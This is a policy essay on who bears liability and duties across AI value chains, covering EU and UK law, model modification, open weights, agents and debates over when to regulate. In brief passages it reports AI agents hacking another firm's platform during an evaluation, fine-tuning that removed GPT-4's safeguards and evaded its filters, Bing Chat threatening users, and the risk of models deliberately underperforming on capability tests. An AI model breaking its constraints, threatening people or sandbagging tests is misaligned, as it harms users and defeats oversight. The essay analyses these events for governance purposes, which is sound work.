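
### Who pays for Ms Smith's rejection

Liability can also encourage safety, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. This works best when the firm that pays is the one that can prevent the harm. In the British recruitment case, equality law applies mostly to the accountancy firm, which made the hiring decision, although the fault lies in the foreign company's training data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the same 2024 document that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems faced the "least clear legal responsibilities".

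The arrangement is sensible because Ms Smith applied to the accountancy firm and may not know who made its software, so she needs a claim against someone she can identify. The risk of paying compensation also gives employers a reason to choose their tools carefully. But a small employer can't easily tell a fair tool from a biased one. If the same model leads fifty employers to reject good applicants, each may face a separate claim while the company that trained the model faces none.

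The accountancy firm could try to recover its money from its supplier, but how much it recovers depends largely on their contract. Suppose a tribunal awards Ms Smith £20,000 and the contract caps the software company's liability at a year's fees, or £3,000. Suppose also that the company abroad accepts no liability for its customers' products. The accountancy firm then pays £17,000, the software company pays £3,000 and the company with the biased records pays nothing.

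Companies can also use contracts to pass costs down the chain. The company abroad might insist on an indemnity, a promise by the software company to cover any losses from claims about its tool. If Ms Smith sued the company abroad and won, the software company would have to reimburse it. A rule that makes upstream developers liable can therefore have little effect on their incentives if they have enough bargaining power to obtain an indemnity.

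A small company often has little choice about such terms. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, explains that training large models takes a lot of capital and becomes more profitable with scale, which limits the number of suppliers. Small British businesses that serve customers directly may also lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A bank buying the same model for thousands of staff could probably negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity in its own favour.

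Limits on liability can still be reasonable. A developer charging a few pounds a month for access can't check every customer's hiring practices, and unlimited liability could force it to raise prices for everyone or refuse risky customers. A cap becomes harder to defend when the harm comes from something only the supplier could have fixed, such as the biased employment records.

### Europe's two liability directives

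The EU planned to address civil liability alongside the AI Act. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), lawmakers expected a proposed AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules, but the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Liability therefore remains mostly a matter of national law, including the laws that implement EU directives.

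The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. When judging defectiveness, a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

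The directive covers software, including cloud services, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* lists component makers, importers and firms that substantially modify a product among those who may also be liable. A patient injured by a faulty medical AI tool could sue its developer and perhaps the developer of the underlying model. Courts have not yet decided whether a model that a tool accesses through an online interface counts as a component.

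This addresses part of the incentive problem because the model's developer may have to pay for a defect even if another company sold the finished product. The patient also isn't bound by a liability cap in a contract she never signed. But the two companies can still negotiate who finally bears the cost, so a powerful supplier may recover some of it from its customer.

A patient who can't see inside the software could find it difficult to prove their case. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* describes cases in which courts must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise, such as when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The safety-breach presumption will probably help more against the builder of a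 high-risk tool than against an ordinary model developer, since the AI Act sets few safety requirements for the model itself.

The directive would do little for Ms Smith. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not a lost job opportunity. If the rejection caused a recognised psychological illness, she might try to claim, but she would have to show that the tool was defective and caused the illness. Her main remedy would remain a discrimination claim, probably against the employer.

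Only individuals can sue under the directive, so the accountancy firm couldn't use it to recover its own losses. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for the resulting harm, which would put the cost back on the downstream developer.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that, as of June 2026, only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, had published drafts. The drafts already differed in ways that could matter to businesses, even though the directive is meant to produce uniform rules. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland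 had not yet published a draft, but that the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline.

If a country passes its law late, an injured person there would generally have to rely on the old rules until then, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. The old rules will also continue to cover products that companies put on the market before the deadline. A substantial update may bring an older product under the new regime, as Jones Day points out, so a developer that replaces the model inside an existing tool could face the stricter rules.

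The UK is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under Britain's strict liability rules. The Legal 500 expects a final report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate. Until then, a British company may face strict liability for software it sells to consumers in the EU but not for the same software sold in the UK.

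### Should duties begin when a model changes hands?

One objection to regulating several links is that the model's developer can't know whether every future use will be safe. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argued that a language model may be used to search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and that good design cannot guarantee fairness in all these uses. Duties on the model would also burden developers whose customers use it only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

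Engler proposed that duties begin when a developer supplies a model commercially for a high-risk use. The developer would have to hand over the model and documentation about its data and training. The downstream developer could then take full responsibility for the finished system. In the recruitment case, the software company would receive a copy of the model and be responsible for whatever the tool did with it.

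A company that reaches a model only through an online interface can't examine its parameters, remove parts of it or change it freely. It may also pay for each test, which discourages thorough testing. If the transfer rule gave the software company its own copy, the company could run thousands of fictional applications through the tool and investigate why the tool preferred some candidates. Regulators would have one company to supervise and wouldn't need to define a general-purpose model, since the rule would cover any pre-trained model in a high-risk product.

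But having a model doesn't give a small company the staff or computing power to repair it. Engler's proposal mainly improves access, so Brown's warning about power, access and capability still applies. The software company would receive documentation about the employment records but not necessarily the records themselves. It might discover the bias and still be unable to remove it without making the tool much worse.

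The proposal also puts all the responsibility on the software company, which is where a weak floor can do harm in the backfiring model. Once the company abroad has transferred its AI model and documents, it has little legal reason to improve them for the software company. Engler could reply that customers with full access would find the faults and buy from someone else. This is a fair reply in a market with several good suppliers, and the game can't settle the question because it doesn't include competition. The reply is less convincing if the customer has only one suitable AI model available.

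Developers may refuse to hand over their models. Engler acknowledged that they may prefer to charge for continued access and protect their intellectual property, but he thought the risks in hiring, medicine and finance justified forcing them to hand the models over. A developer could respond by withdrawing from those markets. Each additional copy would also be another that could be stolen, which is a serious risk if the model has dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.

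Some harms don't involve a commercial transfer. Engler conceded that his proposal would do nothing to stop people from using models to create deepfakes, harass others or spread disinformation, and would probably make the problem mildly worse by encouraging models to circulate. He wanted other laws, such as rules for online platforms, to address these harms. Developers can also give their models away, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did in 2026 when it published the full weights of Kimi K3. A duty that begins with a sale would not apply to the decision to release such a model, even if it covered companies that later built high-risk products on the model.

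A narrower duty could preserve much of the benefit. The EU's July 2026 amendments already require some suppliers to allow targeted access for testing when a customer turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one. Extending that duty to models supplied for high-risk tools would let the software company test for bias without receiving its own copy of the model. The company abroad could remain responsible for the employment records it chose, and the software company for how its tool used the model.

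## Modified models, open weights and agents

So far, each company in the recruitment case has had one role. The roles become harder to assign if the software company retrains the model, if it downloads a copy that nobody can take back, or if the tool starts using services that none of the three companies chose.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The AI Act contains no test for when fine-tuning turns one model into another, so the European Commission supplied one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the company's own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

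If the company abroad trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for a company that modifies it to become a model provider is 10^25 operations. If the software company fine-tunes the model on job descriptions with 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the threshold, it keeps only its duties as the tool's builder. A larger firm that retrains the model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes a model provider.

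The larger firm would have to document its changes and its new training data, but not the whole model. The original model in this example passed the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the modified version inherits this presumption. The firm would therefore also have to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties that apply to the most capable models.

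The Commission made the limit relative because the same amount of new training data takes more computing on a larger model. A fixed limit would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this as a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the amount of computing above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

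Because of this fallback, a firm that modifies the example model with 5 × 10^24 operations becomes a provider if it doesn't know the original figure, but not if it does. The gap between the true line and the fallback can be much wider. For a model just below the systemic-risk threshold, the true line is about a hundred times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask their suppliers for the original figure. The European Commission lists computing resources as part of the file for regulators, but not as part of the documentation for other companies, so a supplier may refuse.

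Orrick also points out that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications are counted together. Two rounds of 6 × 10^24 operations would each fall below the threshold in the example but together exceed it. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It expects that modifying a model will make someone a provider only in exceptional circumstances.

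### Small changes that remove safeguards

The one-third threshold is based on the size of a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and later trains it to refuse harmful requests. The second stage can be much smaller. Someone who wants advice on acquiring chemical weapons only has to undo the refusals, not teach the model chemistry.

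*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers did this at relatively low cost while the model kept most of its abilities. It also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The software company could do the same by training on job descriptions, without noticing.

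A small modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues draw on work by Tom Davidson and others, who found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Most of the techniques they studied improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. If cost and computing are roughly proportional, 1% of the example model's training is 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. Yet on some tests the modified model could match one trained with five times the original computing, or 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Better prompts, and software that lets a model plan and act in steps, can improve performance without any further training.

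The Commission's threshold is still a reasonable way to decide who should write new documentation, because thousands of firms make small adjustments that hardly need any. But regulators can't use it to identify which modified models have lost their safeguards.

It also leaves open who is responsible for the smaller changes. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell the original provider about the changes. Orrick therefore advises providers to write contracts that include reporting duties, audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and indemnities. This would add to the contractual pressure on small downstream firms.

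The gap matters less for the recruitment tool than for a general-purpose model that somebody strips of its safeguards and releases with no high-risk purpose. The software company has to test the recruitment tool because it is high-risk, however little computing the company used to adapt the model, but hardly any of the duties on high-risk tools apply to the stripped model.

### Regulating modifiers directly or through their suppliers

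Governments could put duties on the modifiers themselves. Williams and colleagues suggest registration, updated documentation, tests for new dangerous capabilities and incident reports. A regulator could then act against a firm that had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the original developer to act. The number of firms makes this difficult. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would weigh most on start-ups, some of which might leave the market or ignore the law. Modifiers may also lack the access they need to find out how their changes have affected a model.

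Regulation could instead require upstream developers to do more, such as testing how easily others can remove a model's safeguards, checking who their customers are, watching for fine-tuning on dangerous data and closing offenders' accounts. This keeps the number of regulated firms small and builds on what several large developers already claim to do. But no developer can predict every modification, and developers that face penalties for their customers' changes may ban useful changes or monitor customers closely. The regulator would also have no direct power over whoever modifies the model. Williams and colleagues describe a possible loophole in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

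A government could also leave the statutes unchanged, clarify how negligence law applies to those who modify models, and publish voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and guidance lets officials test a requirement before making it compulsory. However, small firms may never read the guidance. Negligence law applies only after harm has occurred, and it may be hard to prove that a modification was careless.

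Williams and colleagues recommend using these options in stages. Governments should publish guidance now, require any upstream developers they regulate to account for likely modifications, and track harms from modified models. They should regulate modifiers only if the guidance and upstream rules prove insufficient. Even then, the duties would apply only to firms that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe the risk might be unacceptable. Such a firm would have to register and show that its version was safe enough.

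Under the proposal, heavy use of computing would be one warning sign, for example 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Commission's one-third line for the example model. The safeguards test would also apply below that level, which makes the proposal better aimed at the danger than the Commission's line.

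A registration requirement would still miss many cases. A criminal who removes safeguards won't register, though the authorities could at least pursue them for failing to do so. An honest firm that weakens safeguards by accident may have no reason to suspect it, so only testing or a warning by the original developer would help. The evidence for going further was also thin in 2025. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

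### Who controls a model after its release

Many of the upstream measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. With an open-weight model, the developer gives up most of that control on release.

| | Model used through the developer's service | Model downloaded as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use and fine-tuning | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can update the model or repair a safeguard | The developer, for all customers | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to |
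| Who can withdraw the model | The developer, by closing an account or the whole service | Nobody can recall every copy |
| Who can examine the model's parameters | The developer | Anyone with the skill and computing power |

A developer's control over its own service is imperfect. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to follow harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A developer that discovers such a customer can close the account, but Moonshot AI can't withdraw Kimi K3 from someone who has downloaded its weights.

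In an intermediate arrangement, the software company rents an open-weight model from a cloud host, which can log the company's requests and cut off its access. The company could then download the weights and run them itself, outside the host's control. Williams and colleagues leave for later research whether such hosts and model-sharing platforms need duties of their own.

AI models can be open to different degrees. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats openness as a relationship between firms, in which a leading developer lets others run and adapt its model, often for free. The formal definition of open-source AI also requires the freedom to study how a system works and to share the system, and many models advertised as open meet only part of that definition.

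Downloadable weights could help Ms Smith because they give the software company the access that Engler wanted his transfer rule to provide. Engler and Renda likewise recommended that the AI Act discourage the use of general-purpose models through online interfaces in high-risk products. But access to the weights also lets people remove a model's refusals, which is a problem for someone worried about chemical weapons. A single rule on openness would trade one risk against the other, which is a good reason to treat models with dangerous capabilities separately.

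The EU's open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Other models qualify only if their licence lets people use, modify and redistribute them freely. Orrick warns that developers could lose the exemption if their contract terms require reporting of modifications or restrict them, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

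A developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk must keep reducing that risk throughout the model's life, but it can't repair copies on other people's computers. It can publish a better version, but people who removed the safeguards on purpose have no reason to install it. The developer therefore has to do most of the useful work before release, and should test the model as though its safeguards were already gone. Williams and colleagues similarly propose exempting modifiers if the developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

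### Agents that act through other firms' tools

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person sets an AI agent's goal but leaves the agent to work out how to reach it. The accountancy firm might ask an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent could search professional profiles through one company's service, hire another company's agent to rank the candidates and send out the invitations itself.

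Under the AI Act, the firm that sells the agent is a system provider and the accountancy firm is the deployer. Neither chose the company with the ranking agent, so neither could have signed a contract with it in advance. It may also be unclear when the arrangement became high-risk, because the seller might have offered a general office assistant and the accountancy firm might never have asked for an automated ranking.

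*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes that one can define a system's boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that people have clearly separate roles. Agents weaken all three assumptions. Most count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also widen the existing gaps between what the model provider, the system provider and the deployer know. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of "many hands" and conclude that disclosure duties do not solve it.

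In one example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it in its own offices. Anthropic's results would have been a poor guide for the newspaper, even if the company had disclosed all of them. The losses were trivial, but a recruitment agent that behaved well in the software company's tests could fail in the same way with more persuasive applicants.

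Reed and colleagues looked at the AI Act and British rules on online content, data protection and financial services. They argue that regulators assume an organisation knows the risks of its activity and can control them, and that agents weaken both assumptions. A supplier may keep what it knows about a risk confidential, or may not realise that it has created one. Some risks appear only when several firms' products interact. In such cases there may be no document that one company could have sent to another to disclose the risk.

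The proposal would keep the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible, but would also give its suppliers duties based on how much each contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. Microsoft, which funded the research, sells cloud services and AI products and would benefit from a rule that leaves the main responsibility with customers. Still, the proposal would give suppliers more duties than many regulators now impose on them.

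It is also close to the best reply supporters of value-chain laws can make. A company still decides what tools an agent may use, how much it may spend and whether a person must approve its actions, and the law can attach duties to those decisions. For example, the seller could limit the recruitment agent to approved services and have it record each one it uses, and the accountancy firm could insist on approving every rejection. These controls would make an agent easier to supervise, but they would also remove some of the independence customers are paying for. They also work only if the agent stays within them. Reed and colleagues cite OpenAI's agents, which hacked another company's platform in July 2026, as a sign that an agent may break through its constraints.

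### Seven kinds of value chain

Fixed roles were a poor fit even before agents became common. Engler and Renda listed seven business arrangements in 2022 and tried to work out who would be the responsible provider in each under the Commission's draft AI Act.

| Arrangement | Example | Who controls the system |
|---|---|---|
| One firm builds and uses the system | A warehouse company's task-allocation system | The same firm throughout |
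| A contractor builds it for a client | Fraud detection for a bank | The bank manages a system it may not understand |
| A firm sells restricted access | A facial recognition service | The seller; customers can't change it |
| A vendor sells software that customers train | A program for setting college tuition prices | The vendor has the code and the college has the data |
| The product keeps learning after the sale | A voice assistant or robotic arm | The vendor builds it, but the customer's data changes it |
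| One firm trains a model and another fine-tunes it | A chatbot retrained on insurance information | The second firm has the model and can alter it |
| A firm combines several systems | Software that monitors students during exams | The combining firm, with parts from several developers |

The draft fitted the simpler arrangements well but left AI companies some room to avoid a provider's duties in others. In the second arrangement, the bank would have been the provider and the contractor would have had none of a provider's duties, which gave AI companies a reason to work as contractors instead of selling a product. With products that customers train or alter, the customer would have become the provider after a "substantial modification", but the vendor had some freedom to define in its own assessment what counted as one, and so could influence when its duties passed to the customer.

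Engler and Renda expected their list to be incomplete. Fine-tuning through an online interface, which OpenAI had begun to offer, fell between two of the types. The list also left out companies that only collect data, because the draft would never have made them providers. If a data broker had compiled the biased employment records in Ms Smith's case, the draft would have placed no direct duty on it.

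Despite these difficulties, supporters of value-chain laws can argue that legislators are able to assign roles in advance. Every high-risk system would still have had at least one provider, so an applicant or a regulator would always have had somewhere to start. Engler and Renda themselves wanted to clarify the roles, not abandon them. The final Act filled some of the gaps by adding duties for model developers and requiring written agreements between system providers and their suppliers. The argument is convincing about which firm to hold responsible, but less so about whether that firm can comply, since a bank still depends on a contractor who may have moved on to another client.

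### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the most advanced AI by applying the law to large developers as organisations, rather than starting with particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

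Ball and Ramakrishnan take bank regulation as their model because they think frontier AI is more like a bank than a drug. A regulator can approve a drug and expect the pills to stay much the same, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Some of frontier AI's risks also don't come from any one model. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or a developer could combine a skilled agent with a weaker model that holds dangerous biological data, creating a risk that neither posed alone. The hacking incident of July 2026 supports their case, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in the company's own evaluation and there was no customer to share the duties with.

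One objection to rules based on models is that thresholds for training compute go out of date. A rule that applied only once a model showed dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

Critics argue that use-based rules can cover far too much. A Texas bill considered in 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm helps determine who sees the advertisement. Supporters of use-based rules can fairly reply that this is a drafting problem, since a bill could cover tools that rank or reject applicants without covering job advertisements.

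Their stronger reply is that an entity-based law would leave out some people and companies. It would do nothing for Ms Smith, because the software company and the accountancy firm would never come near $1 billion in research spending. It also wouldn't reach someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes the safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach shouldn't be the only one, and they don't discuss systems that perform only specific tasks. Their proposal therefore works better as a rule for the top of the value chain than as a replacement for duties further down. If it counted related companies together, it could also close the subsidiary loophole that worried Williams and colleagues.

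A spending threshold could still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. The European Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A law based on company size would need a similar power to cover that developer, and someone would have to examine the model before using that power.

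## The case for waiting, and the replies to it

Supporters of deferral argue that nobody can write good laws for a technology nobody understands, that early rules go out of date, that rules are expensive even if the danger turns out to be small, and that governments will have time to act once a dangerous capability appears. The last argument matters most, because if the warning would come too late for governments to act, a clumsy early rule might be better than waiting.

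### Writing laws for a technology nobody fully understands

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, asked how a government could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Speaking a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the first global summit on AI safety, he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and he didn't want to leave developers "marking their own homework". The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce to build its own expertise, and he announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech.

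Sunak's other reason for not rushing was that his government would always presume in favour of innovation. That would be a reason for light rules even if everyone understood the risks perfectly. His argument that the risks are not yet understood is narrower and harder to dismiss. A law that bars the release of any model with a certain score on a hacking test is useful only if the score predicts what the model can do to a real network.

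The best reply is that uncertainty about harm can justify delaying some kinds of rules but adopting others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. This is close to the distinction between prescriptive and process rules. The paper uses food law as a comparison, where banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A government that doesn't know whether an ingredient is harmful may have good reason to delay a ban, but it also has reason to require the label, because researchers can't study what people are eating without knowing what is in the food.

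Sunak's argument therefore counts against limiting capabilities, but not against requiring developers to report test results. His plan depended on information that developers could withhold. He said AI companies had trusted the UK with privileged access to their models, but the institute later lost some of that access for a time. Even a government that only wants to study the risks may need a law to secure the information.

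### Rules aimed at last year's technology

Legislators often can't measure danger directly, so they regulate something they can measure, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. These proxies can go out of date quickly. *A Moving Target*, which Anton Leicht wrote just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, uses the EU's AI Act as its main example. The Act's drafters added training-compute thresholds to deal with general-purpose models, but developers then found they could greatly improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering a question. A threshold based on training doesn't count that extra computing.

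SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most advanced models, had the same weakness. Leicht thought its proposed compute thresholds would already have been poor at identifying the most capable models by mid-2025, a year after legislators debated the bill. He opposed the moratorium but admitted that he couldn't have given the US government a very strong answer if it had asked him for an ideal AI law.

Casper and colleagues accept that computing and cost can be poor measures of risk, but reply that thresholds based on them may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well. They add that the harm from a bad threshold depends on what it triggers. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a registration rule only makes its developer fill in some forms, while a ban takes a useful product away from the public. This is a good answer to the problem of harmless models above the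 threshold, but it does less to address dangerous models below it.

Legislators can also make rules easier to update. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) prefer open-ended standards, which leave regulators some discretion, to detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. They note that the AI Act is hard to amend as a whole but allows changes to some key provisions through secondary legislation, technical standards and the code of practice.

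Deferring rules also runs into the problem of proxies. A government that waits must decide what finding would end the wait, and that trigger is also a measurement that can go out of date. Leicht considered laws that take effect only after a model meets some condition and doubted that they would work yet. Companies can't be sure whether a law with a vague condition applies to them, and they could manipulate the test for a precise one, possibly by making a capable model perform badly.

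### The cost of a rule nobody needed

A rule can be expensive even if the danger it addresses never appears. Companies spend money on compliance, and some products arrive late or never. Gans (2024) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The prospect alone seems to have caused the drop. But patents are only a rough measure of useful innovation, and a safety rule for AI may not affect companies the way a liability rule for implants does.

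Removing a bad rule also takes time and political effort. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, but only after companies had spent two years preparing for the original dates. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. On this view, a new rule for a risk that older software already posed adds a burden but little benefit.

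The main reply is that delay also causes losses. Kolt and colleagues argue that when a harm spreads quickly through connected systems, the losses from postponing action often multiply, while those from acting early often grow linearly. To take an invented example, suppose the harm from a fault doubles every month and a safeguard costs £1 million a month. Introducing the safeguard six months early costs an extra £6 million, while introducing it six months late leaves a monthly harm 64 times as large.

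Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone has complete information and may achieve little once the disease has spread widely. They suggest, for example, that regulators could tighten a safety standard when interim tests find a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

The strength of this reasoning depends on the harm. A fault in software that controls power and water supplies could spread to other systems, but an overpriced or inaccurate product usually wouldn't cause that kind of spread. Kolt and colleagues say that the connections between systems are central to the calculation, and leave the details of particular cases to later research. Their argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and can't justify early limits on every use of AI.

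### Would the danger appear in time?

SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes, such as attacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies, called the bill premature in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. It wouldn't have applied to any model publicly available when he wrote. If California waited for clearer evidence, he argued, legislators could write a more precise law, and the federal government, which he considered better suited to the job, might write it instead.

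Many of the bill's supporters replied that by then it would be too late. Ball argued that they had to believe three things at once:

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled. Their developers might release them openly from the start, control them badly or copy a closed model's dangerous abilities into an open one, or a malicious group might build its own.
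3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three. A model that suddenly became useful for cyberattacks could do great damage, because the damage depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He was less worried about control, because companies such as OpenAI could watch for misuse and close accounts, while Meta and Mistral had investors, employees and reputations to consider before releasing something dangerous. He found government indifference hard to believe after the pandemic, when the US government had taken extraordinary powers within weeks.

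His critics don't need all three beliefs, at least in this form. Waiting is safe only if a government can pass and enforce a rule between a convincing warning and serious harm. Even a government that cares a great deal can be too slow. The AI Act's duties for recruitment tools will start more than six years after the Commission proposed the law. California moved faster with its later rules for frontier developers, which supports Ball's point that legislators would respond. But Britain still had no statutory right of access to models in November 2026.

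Ball could answer that governments move much faster in an emergency. He pointed out that the US government could use the Defense Production Act, a law giving the president wide powers over industry, to seize a laboratory's computers and even its office furniture. This is a reasonable answer about speed, but one of the main reasons to wait was to write a better and more precise law, and people rarely write those in an emergency.

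The critics' case doesn't depend on a sudden leap either, although a leap would leave less time to respond. Danger could increase gradually and go unnoticed because nobody ran the right test or because the developer kept the results to itself. There is some evidence of leaps in general ability. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years. But a jump in mathematical ability doesn't show that the ability to cause harm jumps in the same way.

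The critics' argument does require some failure of control, because a dangerous model that stays contained harms nobody. But any one of Ball's four routes would be enough, as he acknowledged, and his list omits theft of a closed model. He defended closed developers on the grounds that they monitor their customers well, but such monitoring wouldn't have prevented the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's own agents, which involved no customer.

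Ball's argument is persuasive in large part because several unlikely things are rarely all true. Suppose someone gives each of his three beliefs a 40% chance. If the beliefs were independent, the chance that all three are true would be only 6.4%. They aren't, because a sudden leap makes a late response more likely. If a leap raises the chance of a late response to 80%, the chance that all three are true doubles to 12.8%. These figures are invented, and even a 6.4% chance might justify action if the possible harm were large enough.

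Still, the years after the bill's defeat went better than many of its supporters feared. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026) that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. Ball was right that California could do without SB 1047 for a while. That doesn't settle whether waiting was the better choice in 2024, because a risk can be unwise to take even if no harm follows.

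### How much evidence is enough?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Casper and colleagues quote him as wanting an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The same year, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

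A ban or a licensing system commits a government much more than a duty to report incidents does, so a high standard for "highly committal" measures is compatible with requiring reports straight away. The researchers also called for incident reporting and for work on transparency requirements, though Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in the reporting.

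The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm arrives.

Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, so a government that waits for more may keep getting biased evidence. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers learned little from it. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, because lawyers advise them that written warnings about a product can be used against them in court.

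Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler associations often survive training that removes the open hostility. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before its fatal launch in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

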